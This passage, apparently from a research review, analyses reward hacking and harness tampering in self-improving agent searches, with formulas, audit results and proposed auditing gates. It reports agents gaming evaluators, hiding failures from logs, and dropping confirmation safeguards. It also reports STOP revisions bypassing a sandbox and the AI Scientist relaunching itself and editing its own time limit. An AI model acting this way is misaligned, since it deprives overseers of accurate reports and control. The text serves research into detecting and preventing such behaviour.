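| Study | What counts as a case | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Zhao and colleagues, earlier study | Public score improves, private score doesn't | 73.8% (KernelBench), 46.8% (ALE-Bench) |
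| Huang and colleagues | Evaluator finds gaming in the session record | 30.5% (open-ended tasks), 2.9% (specific programs) |
| *SOL-ExecBench* | Checks flag and reject the submitted kernel | 14.5% |
| Thaman | Logs show an exploit, whether or not the task succeeds | 0% to 13.9%, depending on the model |

An average of these rates would be meaningless because they count different things. A kernel that fails to speed up training but involves no cheating counts in the first row and probably in none of the others. An agent that reads the answer file and then solves the problem properly counts in the last row but not in the first. The units also differ, since a search of 100 steps has many more chances to go wrong than a single attempt.

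*EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026), a survey of 373 studies of language-model evaluation and safety, calculates no pooled effect across incompatible outcomes and avoids comparing numbers between papers whose methods measured different things. Comparisons within a study are safer. Thaman gave identical tasks to two DeepSeek models with the same underlying architecture and initial training. The model trained further mainly by reinforcement learning exploited the tasks in 13.9% of runs, compared with 0.6% for the other.

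None of the rates in the table comes from agent search. Zhao and colleagues and *SOL-ExecBench* studied agents that optimise other code, while Huang and colleagues and Thaman studied agents that worked on assigned tasks with fixed harnesses.

Agent search can also overfit. *Hierarchical Self-Improvement* (2026) cites an evaluation in which automatically evolved harnesses could overfit severely and sometimes did no better than simple methods that use more computation on each task. But searching over agents doesn't always increase gaming. *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (2026) describes a search in which the gaming rate on held-out kernel tasks fell from 55% for the starting agent to 39% and then 32% for later agents in its lineage.

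## Why choosing among many candidates makes gaming more likely

A search over agent designs gets a new chance to find a flaw in its evaluator with every candidate, while an agent working on a single task gets only one. The search then builds on whatever scored well. As a result, it can come across a rare exploit, choose a winner whose high score is mostly luck, or give an undeserving candidate many descendants.

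### Finding rare exploits

Suppose each candidate has a small probability p of containing an edit that games the evaluator. If the candidates are independent, all N of them are clean with probability (1 − p)^N, so the search meets at least one exploit with probability

P = 1 − (1 − p)^N.

With p = 0.001, this is about 8% for 80 candidates and 99% for 5,000. It passes 50% at 693 candidates.

The true value of p surely differs between evaluators. The DGM's side experiment on hallucination produced at least one gaming candidate in 150 iterations. If the true rate there were one in 150, a search of 80 candidates would have a 41% chance of producing at least one exploit. One run is far too little evidence to estimate p, but it suggests that 0.001 isn't especially pessimistic when candidates can edit code that the evaluator relies on.

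The formula's weak point is its assumption that candidates are independent, since the same evaluator scores every candidate in a search. Suppose nine evaluators in ten are sound, and the tenth has a flaw that each candidate exploits with probability 0.01. The average p is still 0.001, but a search of 5,000 candidates now has only a 10% chance of producing an exploit, because nine evaluators in ten have no flaw to exploit. With the flawed evaluator, a search of just 80 candidates has a 55% chance of producing one. In this case the quality of the evaluator matters much more than the size of the search.

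The risk can also rise when new candidates depend on earlier ones. The meta agent in ADAS reads earlier designs and their scores before it writes the next one, so a trick that worked once may become more likely to appear in later designs.

### Luck in the winning score

A high score can be wrong even if no candidate games anything. Write a candidate's proxy score as X = Q + E, where Q is its true quality and E is the error from testing it on a limited number of tasks. Assume that both follow normal distributions and are independent, that Q has mean μ and standard deviation s, and that E has mean zero and standard deviation e. The best estimate of a candidate's quality, given its score, is then

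μ + h²(X − μ), where h² = s² / (s² + e²).

Here h² is the share of the variation in scores that reflects real differences between candidates. If h² is one third, a candidate that scores 30 points above average is probably only about 10 points better than average.

The winner's score is on average κ√(s² + e²) above the mean, where κ is the expected maximum of N draws from a standard normal distribution. Only the fraction h² of that lead is real. The winner's score therefore overstates its quality by

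(1 − h²) κ√(s² + e²) = κe² / √(s² + e²).

For example, with 50 test tasks, an average success rate of 40% and an assumed spread in true quality of s = 5 points, the error is e = √(0.4 × 0.6 / 50), or 6.9 points, and h² is 0.34.

| | 80 candidates | 5,000 candidates |
|---|---|---|
| κ | 2.43 | 3.68 |
| Winner's expected score | 60.7% | 71.4% |
| Winner's expected true quality | 47.1% | 50.8% |

With 50 test tasks, the score overstates the chosen agent's quality by about 14 points in a search over 80 candidates and 21 points in a search over 5,000. The larger search does find a better agent, but its true quality is less than 4 points higher, while its score is nearly 11 points higher. Using 500 tasks would reduce the overstatement to about 2 points for 80 candidates and 3 for 5,000.

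These figures also show that a search can find an exploit without selecting the candidate that uses it. A trick that adds 20 points would raise an average candidate's score to 60%, about the same as the luckiest of 80 honest candidates. A candidate whose trick produces a near-perfect score would easily score highest.

The example probably exaggerates the problem, because candidates that attempt the same tasks share some of their error. If the tasks happen to be easy, every score rises and the ranking doesn't change. Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, derive a version of the formula that separates shared error from error specific to one candidate. In their experiments, candidate-specific error made up 44% to 60% of the error variance in measured gains. If half of the error variance in the example is candidate-specific, the overstatement falls to about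 8 points for 80 candidates and 13 for 5,000.

*Winning by Peeking* (2026) measured selection bias in automated searches over ordinary machine-learning models. The bias grew with the number of candidates but reached only 0.27 percentage points, compared with a common upper bound of 1.30. Some of that difference arises because the bound and the measurement use different baselines.

Hu and Tang had small Qwen language models repeatedly rewrite their own instructions. In each generation, the model wrote four new versions, and the loop kept the best one if it beat the current version on a fixed set of tasks. When that set had 16 tasks, the final instructions scored 13 to 20 points higher on it than on a separate set of 600 tasks. With 256 tasks, the gap was 1 to 5 points.

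The problem also appeared in GEPA, an existing tool for improving prompts. With 16 selection tasks, its scores implied a gain of 38.8 points at classifying questions, but the real gain was 19.2. On a set of banking queries, it reported a gain of 18.8 points when the real gain was about 1. An inflated score doesn't necessarily mean the search chose badly. Larger selection sets made GEPA's reports more accurate but didn't reliably lead it to better prompts, partly because a fixed number of test runs then covered far fewer candidates.

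These experiments involved instructions rather than agent code. Hu and Tang expect the overstatement to be larger when a candidate's results vary randomly from run to run, as an agent's usually do. The DGM's best Polyglot agent scored lower on the full benchmark, which fits this pattern. Zhang and colleagues report that three Polyglot runs averaged 40.7% with a standard deviation of 2.3 points. This shows the search is repeatable, but it doesn't rule out inflated scores, because luck can raise the winning score in every run.

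### Descendants of a high scorer

So far we have assumed that the search uses scores only to pick a winner at the end. Agent searches also use scores to decide which designs to build on, and there an exploit has a different effect from luck.

In the DGM, an agent's chance of becoming a parent depends on its score and on how many working children it already has. Consider an archive of 20 childless agents that all truly solve 30% of the tasks, one of which has gamed its score up to 60%. The DGM's formula gives that agent a weight of 0.73 and each of the others 0.12, so it is chosen as a parent 24% of the time instead of 5%.

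After the gamed agent has five working children, its weight is back down to 0.12. But if the children inherit the trick, each also scores 60% and starts with the full weight of 0.73. Assuming the honest agents still have no children, the parent and its five children together now get 63% of the draws. The term that was meant to spread the search instead passes the parent's advantage to its children.

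If the first agent had got its 60% by luck, its children would score about 30%, and the six agents together would get 24% of the draws, roughly their share of the archive. Unlike luck in one test, an exploit written into the harness passes to the next generation, until a later edit happens to remove it.

Gaming helps weak agents most under this rule. Raising a score from 30% to 60% multiplies an agent's weight by six, while raising it from 60% to 90% multiplies the weight by only 1.3, because the formula levels off at high scores.

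An archive limits the damage somewhat, because a search that always built on its highest scorer would draw only the gamed agent until something beat it. In the example above, the honest agents still get 37% of the draws, and they remain available as starting points if somebody discovers the trick. But the archive doesn't correct a false score, and the search still reports its highest scorer at the end.

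An exploit can also spread without a parent passing it on. In ADAS, the meta agent can borrow ideas from any earlier design, and it could copy an exploit in the same way. Hu and colleagues describe how the best agent for visual puzzles combined ideas about feedback that had first appeared in iterations 5, 11 and 12.

### When more selection lowers quality

In the noise model above, a larger search always finds a better agent, if only slightly. That isn't true of every way in which a measure can fail. In 2018 David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant distinguished four forms of Goodhart's law:

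- Regressional: choosing by score also chooses for luck, as in the noise model.
- Extremal: score and quality agree among ordinary designs but come apart among the unusual ones that reach the top.
- Causal: somebody raises a quantity that usually accompanies quality but doesn't cause it, such as the stock phrases that Wahi's model judge rewarded.
- Adversarial: another agent manipulates the measure for its own ends. Node 114 would count only if a model removed the markers in order to raise the score.

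The best-known measurements of how selection can reduce quality come from best-of-n sampling, in which a language model writes n answers to a prompt and a reward model selects the one it scores highest. The reward model's scores predict which answers people would prefer. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) used one reward model as the "gold" standard in place of human judges and trained proxy models on its preferences. They then selected answers with the proxies and scored those answers with the gold model.

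They measured selection pressure by how far the selected answers depart from what the model normally writes. For best-of-n this is

K = ln n − (n − 1)/n,

which is 3.4 for n = 80 and 7.5 for n = 5,000. The gold reward roughly followed √K × (α − β√K). It rises at first, peaks where √K = α/2β, and then falls while the proxy's score keeps rising. The constants α and β changed smoothly with the size of the proxy model, so Gao and colleagues could predict the height of the peak.

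*Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) shows that the curve depends on which outputs the proxy misjudges. It calculates the effect of best-of-n exactly for a small set of possible outputs, with n up to 4,096. When the proxy overrates rare bad outputs, true reward first rises to about 0.68 and then falls towards 0.10. When its largest error is on an output that is already common, true reward falls from the start. The rare case is more worrying for agent search, because a small pilot would look healthy only because the exploit hadn't turned up yet.

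A better evaluator can support more selection, but the returns diminish quickly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, trained proxy models on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons of answers, then used them to choose among up to 8,192 answers per prompt. The peak true reward grew roughly with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons. For their smallest proxy, a plain logarithm fitted almost as well, so the slow growth is better established than the exact formula. They also prove that, in an idealised setting, the limited information in the comparisons limits the possible gain however strong the selection, which explains why quality stops rising but not why it falls.

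One possible remedy is to rely less on the highest score. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) gives a theorem on the threshold beyond which more selection lowers true reward, and uses it to tune softer selection rules. *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) tested a soft rule on models that control robots. The rule chose at random among 75 candidate actions, with higher-scoring actions more likely to be chosen. The benefit was modest, and no single setting was best for both safety and task performance under every type of error. The DGM already chooses its parent agents in a similar way.

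All of these experiments select among answers or actions from a fixed model. An agent search also builds new candidates from earlier winners, so its selection pressure accumulates over generations. Designers therefore can't use a best-of-n curve to determine how many candidates a search can safely choose among.

### Gaming as an equilibrium

The arguments so far depend on chance or on particular flaws. In *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, Wang and Huang (2026) argue more generally that gaming is inevitable whenever an evaluator covers only part of what matters. They adapt a 1991 economic model in which Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom showed that employees shift effort towards the parts of a job that the employer measures.

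In Wang and Huang's model, an agent divides a fixed budget of effort among several qualities, with diminishing returns on each. A quality has a true importance w and, if the evaluator measures it, a reward r. The number λ, between 0 and 1, represents how much the evaluation, as opposed to the designers' real goal, drives the agent's behaviour. The agent then acts as if the importance of a quality were

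λr + (1 − λ)w if the evaluator measures it, and
(1 − λ)w if it doesn't.

Unmeasured qualities lose a larger share of their weight than measured ones, so effort moves away from them.

Suppose a coding agent has 100 units of effort to spend on correctness, which the tests measure, and security, which they don't. Both matter equally (w = r = 1), and e units of effort on either produce √e units of quality. The ideal split is 50–50. With λ = 0.5, the agent gives correctness 80 units and security 20, and total quality falls from 14.1 to 13.4, a loss of about 5%. With λ = 0.9, the split is 99–1 and the loss is 23%. So even if some distortion is inevitable, it can range from minor to severe, and the theorem doesn't determine how large it is.

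The central result seems right under the model's assumptions, except that the agent may lose nothing by ignoring an unmeasured quality that gets no effort even in the ideal split. Calling the result "reward hacking" is more debatable, because an agent that puts 80 units into correctness does write more correct code, and its test score is accurate. It is more like the agent that fixed bugs while publishing passwords than the one that skipped failing tests.

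Wang and Huang also argue that the problem grows without limit as agents get more tools. Each pair of tools can interact, so the number of qualities to check grows roughly with the square of the number of tools. If every pair matters, 5 tools give 15 qualities and 20 tools give 210. Unless the evaluation budget grows as fast, the share of qualities the evaluator covers approaches zero.

This argument is weaker because the share of interactions an evaluator covers isn't a measure of harm. An evaluator could miss thousands of trivial interactions and still catch the few that matter. The proof also assumes that distortion increases as coverage falls, which the earlier result doesn't establish.

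An obvious objection is that an end-to-end test covers the important interactions between tools, because a bug fix fails if any of them goes wrong. Wang and Huang reply that a single score measures only one dimension. But the agent in their model maximises a single weighted sum of many qualities, so one number can reflect all of them if the weights are right, which is the difficult part in practice.

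It is also unclear how well the model applies to agent search, because it describes an agent that has already found its best allocation of effort, while a search of a few dozen candidates may stop far from any optimum. The model is more useful for predicting the direction of change. Designs that neglect unscored qualities will tend to win if this frees up effort for the scored ones. Wang and Huang report no experiments, but they propose giving the same AI model more tools and checking whether its unmeasured qualities get worse.

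Finally, they conjecture that agents above some level of capability will start to degrade the evaluation itself. Node 114 ran on a model that is modest by current standards, which suggests that high capability isn't always necessary for this.

### How many candidates searches score

The best-known agent searches tried far fewer than 5,000 candidates. ADAS ran for 25 iterations on visual puzzles and 30 on each of four other subjects. SICA ran for 15. The DGM ran for 80 in a main run and 150 in the hallucination experiment. If each candidate independently had a probability p = 0.001 of containing an exploit, a search of 15 candidates would have a 1.5% chance of finding at least one, and a search of 150 would have a 14% chance.

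These counts leave out some attempts. For example, the meta agent in ADAS can revise a design up to five times if the design fails with an error, and researchers may try several versions of a search before they publish one.

Cost is one reason for the small numbers. The DGM's SWE-bench run cost about $275 per candidate, so 5,000 candidates would cost roughly $1.4 million at that rate. But Zhang and colleagues estimate that testing an agent on 60 Polyglot tasks with o3-mini costs $5. Testing 5,000 agents that way would cost $25,000, plus the cost of writing them. Searches with thousands of candidates are already affordable on cheap tasks.

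Thousands of candidates are common when each is a single answer or a small program, as in best-of-n experiments and searches for faster GPU kernels.

Agent searches can also reach such numbers collectively. A hundred searches of 80 candidates each would score 8,000 designs. At p = 0.001, they would produce about eight exploits in total, and more than 90 of the searches would probably produce none.

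## How often flawed edits appear in released runs and how long they persist

The risk of rare exploits depends on how often candidates contain bad edits, and the DGM's hallucination experiment is too small to estimate that rate. Wang, Zhang and Shao used a language model to check the code changes from each iteration in the published records of five systems and list every edit that broke the integrity of the process. The model flagged at least one such edit in most iterations of ADAS, Hyperagents and the DGM. However, the audit covers a much wider class of edits than gaming, and the reliability of its totals depends on how accurately the model identified these edits.

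### What counts as tampering

Wang, Zhang and Shao call these edits harness tampering. The name extends "reward tampering", an older term for interference with the process that computes a reward, to the whole self-improvement loop. An edit counts as harness tampering if it creates an illusory gain or breaks an integrity rule without making the agent more capable, even if there was no bad intention and the score did not rise.

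Each tampered edit gets two labels. The first is the functional role of the edited code. The five roles are running candidates, scoring them, selecting among them, recording what happened and passing designs on. The second is the obligation that the edit violates. The seven obligations include authorization (the agent must have permission), provenance (data must come from the right source), completeness (nothing may be missing), representational fidelity (the record must match what happened) and procedural integrity (the process must follow its own rules).

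For example, suppose a candidate attempts 50 tasks, solves 20, fails 20 and crashes on the other 10. Its score should be 40%. An edit that leaves crashed tasks out of the average raises the score to 50%. This edit violates the completeness obligation in the evaluation role. Another edit might leave the crashes out of the log but still count them as failures. That also violates completeness, but in the recording role, and the score stays at 40%. The audit would count each edit as one finding, although only the first games the score.

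### Testing the auditors on planted edits

Wang, Zhang and Shao first tested possible auditors on edits they had planted, because nobody knows in advance which edits in a real run are tampered. They inserted matched pairs into recorded changes from real runs, each with one tampered edit and one benign edit. In the example above, the benign edit might list the crashes separately but still count them as failures. Pairing makes it harder for an auditor to do well just by flagging every edit that touches the scoring code.

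Vocabulary doesn't reveal which edits were tampered with either. fastText, a simple classifier that relies on the words in a text, scored 39.7% on F1, below the 51.0% for random guessing. F1 combines the share of tampered edits found with the share of flags that are correct.

In the classification task, the auditors received the line numbers of an edit and decided whether it was tampering. In the localization task, they received the full change and the earlier version of every file it touched, and had to find the tampered lines themselves. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 was the best classifier, with 90.4% accuracy, while the weakest general-purpose model scored 53.7%. Localization was harder, and the general-purpose models each found between 24.8% and 86.7% of the planted tampering.

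For the real audit, Wang, Zhang and Shao chose GPT-5.6 Luna, a small OpenAI model that cost 3.2% as much as the larger Sol on the localization task. The table compares both with Qwen 3.5 9B, a much smaller model that received extra training for the task. The last column shows how many flags would be correct if one edit in 20 were tampered with.

| Auditor | Tampered edits found | Benign edits flagged | Correct flags if 1 edit in 20 is tampered |
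|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 86.7% | 9.3% | 33% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 74.9% | 6.3% | 38% |
| Qwen 3.5 9B, after training | 83.4% | 81.2% | 5% |

About 38% of Luna's flags would be correct because few of the edits are tampered. Out of 1,000 edits, 50 would be tampered and 950 benign, and Luna would flag about 37 of the tampered ones and 60 of the benign ones. If half the edits were tampered, 92% of its flags would be correct, so a balanced test can overstate how reliable an auditor's flags are on a codebase where tampering is rare.

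Wang, Zhang and Shao suggest using the trained Qwen model as a first screen because it finds most of the tampering. But it flags benign edits almost as readily, so it would save a human reviewer very little work.

All the auditors were worse at labelling an edit's role and obligation than at detecting the edit, partly because an auditor scored zero on both labels for any tampered edit it missed.

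### Findings in the released runs

The audit covered the main runs of ADAS, the DGM, Hyperagents and AFlow, a system that searches over workflows for language models. It excluded baseline and ablation runs. Wang, Zhang and Shao also included ScientistOne, an automated-research system, as a boundary case. Its agents edit their workspaces and shared environment settings, but ScientistOne doesn't evolve its harness.

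Luna reviewed each iteration in a single call. The last column below shows the average number of findings that the final best agent carried from its lineage.

| System | Iterations with a finding | Total findings | Findings per iteration | Findings in the final best agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ADAS | 84.6% | 145 | 1.12 | No lineage available |
| Hyperagents | 73.6% | 425 | 0.94 | 5.2 |
| DGM | 63.1% | 166 | 1.18 | 3.5 |
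| ScientistOne | 29.6% | 17 | 0.31 | 1.0 |
| AFlow | 18.3% | 21 | 0.18 | 0.3 |

The DGM had fewer affected iterations than ADAS but more findings per iteration, because its affected iterations had nearly two findings each on average.

ADAS shows the opposite pattern, with findings spread more evenly than chance would predict. Its totals imply about 130 iterations. If the 145 findings had been spread across them at random, about a third of the iterations would have had none, but only 15% did. This suggests a recurring cause. ADAS's meta agent may write the same flaw into each new design, or Luna may tend to report one problem whenever someone asks it to look for problems.

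The systems aren't directly comparable because ADAS writes a whole new agent in each iteration, while the DGM edits an existing codebase. More new code gives an auditor more to flag, rightly or wrongly.

### False alarms and missed edits

Even a low false-positive rate adds up. Suppose an iteration contains ten benign edits, and Luna has an independent 6.3% chance of flagging each one. The chance of at least one false flag is

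1 − (1 − 0.063)^10 = 48%.

That is higher than the reported rates for AFlow and ScientistOne. False alarms alone could produce the DGM's rate of 63.1% if each iteration had about 15 benign edits. Producing the Hyperagents rate would take about 20 per iteration, and the ADAS rate about 29. These counts are high but not implausible for a large code change, so the share of affected iterations is weak evidence that most of those iterations contain real tampering.

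Luna also misses about a quarter of planted tampering, which pushes the estimate the other way. If its error rates carry over to real code, the expected number of findings per iteration is

0.749 × tampered edits + 0.063 × benign edits.

The DGM's 1.18 findings would then correspond to 1.58 tampered edits per iteration if there were no benign edits, or 0.73 if there were ten. The estimate falls to zero only at about 19 benign edits. So the DGM runs probably contain some real tampering, but the amount is very uncertain.

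It is also uncertain whether the error rates carry over. The 6.3% figure is based only on the benign edits that Wang, Zhang and Shao planted. If Luna flagged another line in the same change, the benchmark counted it as neither a hit nor a false alarm. The researchers did manually inspect a sample of Luna's predictions on natural code, which is a useful check, but most of the 774 findings across the five systems are still a model's judgements.

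Real edits can also be harder to judge than planted ones. In one Hyperagents run, the agent had to predict which research papers a conference would accept. One version accepted 94% of them, and its accuracy fell to 52%. The next edit told the agent to reject borderline papers and aim for an overall rejection rate of 55% to 65%. Two careful human auditors could easily disagree about this edit, because it could be a sensible correction to a reviewer that had become too lenient, or it could raise accuracy just by matching how often conferences reject papers, without improving the agent's judgement. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge in *Hyperagents* that controlling for typical acceptance rates would strengthen this part of their evaluation.

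Nobody seems to have published a replication of the audit, and the systems' developers don't seem to have published a reply. A second audit would be fairly easy, since the logs are public. Sol would cost about 31 times as much as Luna, but running it on a random sample of iterations would show how often the two models agree. A model from another company would be a better test, because Luna and Sol may miss the same flaws. Undoing some of the flagged edits and rerunning the agents would help show how much those edits changed the scores, which neither the share of affected iterations nor the number of findings measures.

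*Reward Hacking in Self-Improving Code Agents* reports rates that don't depend on a model's assessment of the code. It appears to be the study that Zhao and colleagues later added to their SpecBench paper. Because it covers the programs that agents write rather than edits to their harnesses, it can't confirm Luna's findings.

### Different systems, different kinds of tampering

In Hyperagents, 59% of the findings concerned evaluation. This looks odd at first, because the agents couldn't edit the official evaluator.

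The likely explanation is that the agents wrote evaluation code of their own. One added a performance tracker that records the scores of successive generations and measures improvement by subtracting the average of five older scores from the average of the five most recent ones. The tracker pools scores from all types of task unless the caller names one. In one run, scores were around 0.6 for reviewing papers and 0.8 for making a robot walk. If the five older scores came from the paper task and the five recent ones from the robot task, the tracker would show a gain of about 0.2 even if nothing had improved. The official score would be unaffected, but the agent might use the false trend to decide what to change next.

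Some of the findings may also concern ordinary task code. Two of the four kinds of task in *Hyperagents*, reviewing papers and grading mathematics, are themselves evaluation. An auditor could easily mislabel an edit to the grading prompt as a change to the evaluation role, when the prompt is what the search is meant to improve.

Code of this kind can also be very useful. In another case, an agent's own diagnostics showed that it was accepting 99% of papers, with 49% accuracy, and accuracy rose to 63% after a correction. A rule against writing any evaluation code would have prevented that correction.

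The DGM's findings were spread more widely. Recording was the most common role, at 30%, and the most common violations were of representational fidelity (27%) and completeness (22%). Node 114, which removed the markers from its log, would probably also count as a recording edit, but it came from a side experiment and the audit covered only the main runs.

Edits to how agents run were the most common in ADAS (42%) and ScientistOne (41%). AFlow's findings were most often about evaluation (38%), and 48% were provenance violations. AFlow had only 21 findings and ScientistOne 17, so judging a few findings differently would change their percentages noticeably.

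Wang, Zhang and Shao conclude that a check aimed at a single role or obligation would miss much of the tampering. For instance, a locked evaluator would prevent edits to the official score, but it wouldn't make the agent's own logs complete. Their conclusion seems right even though the labels are less reliable than the findings, because random labelling errors would tend to make the systems look more alike, and the systems still look quite different.

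### How early edits survive

To see whether flawed edits survive selection, Wang, Zhang and Shao identified the best agent at each iteration by the system's own criterion, followed its parent links back to the start, and counted the findings still active. In Hyperagents and the DGM, some findings from the first ten iterations were still active at the end of runs of 80 to 100 iterations. The AFlow and ScientistOne runs lasted at most 20 iterations and accumulated few findings. Several of their final agents had none, including AFlow's agent for HumanEval, a set of short Python programming tasks.

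An early edit can spread more widely because more later agents can be built on it. Zhang and colleagues describe how one agent in the DGM's SWE-bench run, node 24, led to a burst of later innovations. A flaw in node 24 could have spread to all of them.

Some flaws also make their own removal less likely. In the DGM, a model proposes the next improvement based on the log of a failed task. If an earlier edit stopped the log from recording certain errors, the model would be less likely to propose changes to that part of the code. A flaw that causes visible failures is much more likely to be repaired.

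Persistence alone doesn't show that tampering helped these agents win, because they could simply have inherited the flaws. The final DGM agents carried 3.5 findings on average, about what three average iterations would add. The final Hyperagents carried 5.2, equivalent to five or six iterations. The winning lineages were probably longer than that, so the winners may have accumulated fewer findings than expected from their number of edits.

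The previous section's argument about winners having more descendants applies only to tampering that raises the score, and many of the cases found may not have raised it. A direct test would compare winning lineages with equally long lineages that ended in weaker agents. If selection favours tampering, the winning lineages should contain more cases.

### The DGM's clean bill of health

In the audit, Luna flagged nearly two thirds of the DGM's iterations. This seems to contradict the DGM paper, in which Zhang and colleagues report no evidence of harmful or malicious behaviour and say the agents' edits were mainly aimed at better coding.

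Both can be right, because the audit didn't check for harm or malice. Suppose a tool produces 10,000 lines of output and an edit keeps only the last 200 so that the model can read them. If there is no notice that the rest was dropped, an auditor could reasonably call this a breach of completeness, even though the edit is an honest attempt to write a better coding agent. A user might never notice the missing lines, or might lose an hour because the error message was on line 50.

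The two checks also differed in thoroughness. Zhang and colleagues monitored the agents' performance and code changes during the experiments, which is a reasonable way to notice an agent that tries to delete files or attack another computer. This monitoring is less likely to catch code that omits some failures from a log, because such code may look completely normal. Some of Luna's findings are surely false alarms, so the true number of flawed iterations may be lower than the audit suggests.

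The audit isn't evidence that the DGM produced malicious agents, but the agents' records may still be incomplete or inaccurate. The DGM paper warns that edits made to improve benchmark performance could accidentally introduce vulnerabilities.

### Auditing lineages as a defence

Automated auditing is a useful safeguard because a cheap model can read every change in a run, which a human usually can't do. But it requires good records. Zhang and colleagues released the prompts, tool calls, code changes, failures and evaluation results from *Hyperagents* so that others could audit them. Wang, Zhang and Shao couldn't trace inheritance in ADAS because the published material isn't enough to reconstruct which design led to which.

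An audit at the end of a run may come too late. If a flaw entered at iteration 5, dozens of later agents may depend on it, and removing it could change all of their scores. Repeating the search from that point would be expensive. *Falsifiable Release Gates for Self-Improving Systems* (2026) argues on similar grounds that a one-off audit isn't enough. It proposes that every new capability pass a gate with criteria declared in advance, because what matters is whether each addition preserves the safety of what came before.

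The simplest gate would audit each candidate before it enters the archive and reject any that the auditor flags. Luna wrongly flags 6.3% of benign edits, so with ten benign edits per candidate, this gate would reject 48% of clean candidates. A second auditor, Sol, could review Luna's flags before anyone acts on them. If their errors were independent, requiring both to agree would reduce the false-positive rate to 0.6% per edit, but also reduce the share of tampering caught from 75% to 65%. Two models from the same family probably make some of the same mistakes, so the real reduction in false alarms would be smaller.

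Repeated attempts weaken any such gate. If Luna had an independent 25% chance of missing each tampered edit, there would be a 76% chance that at least one of five got through. The chances aren't independent when the edits are nearly identical, since a model that detects a trick once will usually detect it again. But a search tries variations and keeps the ones that pass. An auditor that works well on old logs may therefore do worse as a gate, because the search selects for edits the auditor misses.

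Another kind of gate tests what an edit does. *Self-Healing Harness for Runtime Oversight of Agent Self-Modification* (2026) describes a wrapper that lets an agent revise its operating rules but not its model. After each turn, the wrapper checks whether the agent has stalled or got worse. If so, it writes the finding to a workspace, where the agent can read it and propose a new rule. The rule stays provisional until replays of earlier cases or trials on new ones support it and show no regression.

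This would help keep flawed edits from persisting, because no edit becomes permanent by default and the agent can return to its earlier rules. It would probably catch changes that make the agent visibly worse. It is less useful against gaming, since a rule that exploits the evaluator will also score well in a replay with the same evaluator. The design reduces this risk by accepting an optional outside verifier and giving its evidence priority over a judged score, but someone has to supply a verifier that the agent can't fool.

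Some problems appear only while an agent is running. Liu, Guo and colleagues point out in *Auditing Agent Harness Safety* that a harness can return a correct and harmless answer after using resources it had no permission to use or passing information to the wrong agent. If the breach depends on which files or messages the agent encounters, the code may show little sign of it. An auditor that reads only the edits would then need help from one that reads the record of what the agent did.

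## Unsafe behaviour that a task score does not register

Some candidates solve their tasks honestly but behave unsafely, like the bug-fixing agent that published passwords. A search can produce them in two main ways. If a safeguard takes time or blocks some successes, removing it raises the score, so the search is more likely to keep candidates without it. If a safeguard has no effect on the score, the search does not select for keeping it, and a later edit can delete it by accident.

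### A confirmation step that costs two points

Suppose a coding agent's harness asks for confirmation before running any command that could destroy data. No human is present during the evaluation, so a second model approves or rejects each one, and it sometimes blocks a harmless command. The agent solves 48% of the benchmark's tasks with the confirmation step and 50% without it.

The step may still be well worth having. Suppose that in every 200 real jobs it saves one database and makes four jobs fail. The benefit then outweighs the harm if losing a database is worse than failing four jobs. But the benchmark runs each task in a disposable copy of the project, where deleting a database does no harm, so only the failures affect the score.

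Under the DGM's formula for choosing parents, an agent that scores 50% gets a weight of 0.50 and one that scores 48% gets 0.45. The search is therefore about 11% more likely to build on the higher-scoring agent, which lacks the step, and the advantage applies again in every generation.

Noise hides some of this difference. If each agent attempts its own random sample of 60 tasks, the agent without the step scores higher only about 59% of the time. This rises to 74% with 500 tasks and 98% with 5,000. Adding tasks is a good way to avoid selecting agents that scored well by luck, but here it also makes the search more likely to remove the safeguard.

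Even a check that never blocks anything can lower an agent's score. SICA's scoring formula also rewards speed, so a check that adds 30 seconds lowers the score by 0.25 × 30/300 = 0.025, as much as losing five percentage points of accuracy.

A search can lose a safeguard that doesn't lower the task score, such as a line in the prompt that tells the agent to warn the user before overwriting a file. No task tests for the warning. If each edit has a 2% chance of dropping the line and no edit restores it, the line has a 36% chance of surviving 50 edits. Selection can also remove the line indirectly, when a rewrite of the prompt leaves it out but raises the score for some other reason.

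### Ignored limits in the Self-Taught Optimizer

An early experiment with self-editing harnesses produced examples of both. In *Self-Taught Optimizer (STOP)*, Zelikman, Lorch and colleagues (2023) started with a short program called an improver, which asks a language model for better versions of some code and returns the highest-scoring one. They then ran the improver on its own code, leaving the model unchanged.

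The improver was supposed to limit how often it called the model and the scoring function, but at first nothing strictly enforced these limits. Most of the early programs stayed within them, but the ones that didn't performed better, so the improver selected them. This is a simple case of selection against a constraint that reduces performance, although Zelikman and colleagues give no numbers for it. The model also often left the limits out when it rewrote the improver, for "simplification", which looks more like drift than selection.

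The researchers did measure how often revisions showed signs of bypassing a different safeguard, a sandbox. This is a restricted environment for running untrusted code, and a setting in the improver's code switched it on. The model wrote 10,000 independent revisions of the original improver, and a simple text search flagged signs that 0.42% of GPT-4's revisions and 0.12% of GPT-3.5's would run code outside the sandbox. A warning in the code against changing the setting made no significant difference (0.46% and 0.17%). When GPT-4 or GPT-3.5 commented on the change, the stated reason was efficiency or something similar.

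Every revision started from the same program and no score filtered them, so these rates describe what the models propose before any selection. The fault was therefore already present in the base models, at least with this prompt. At a rate of 0.42%, a search of 80 candidates would have a 29% chance of producing at least one such edit, and a search of 500 an 88% chance. Its spread would then depend on whether running outside the sandbox raised the score, which the experiment did not test.

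STOP also produced ordinary gaming. One version of the scoring function reported an accuracy of over 1,000% because a program returned its predictions in an unexpected format. A score that high makes the problem obvious, but an improver can leave its sandbox and still have a normal score.

### The AI Scientist's time limit

*The AI Scientist* (2024) describes a system in which language models propose machine-learning research, edit and run the experiment code, and write a paper about the results. The code ran with very little sandboxing. In one run, the system wrote code that relaunched itself, and the number of processes grew until a person had to intervene. In another, it saved a copy of the model after every training update, which took up nearly a terabyte of storage. When experiments exceeded their time limit, it sometimes tried to edit the code to extend the limit instead of making the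 experiment faster.

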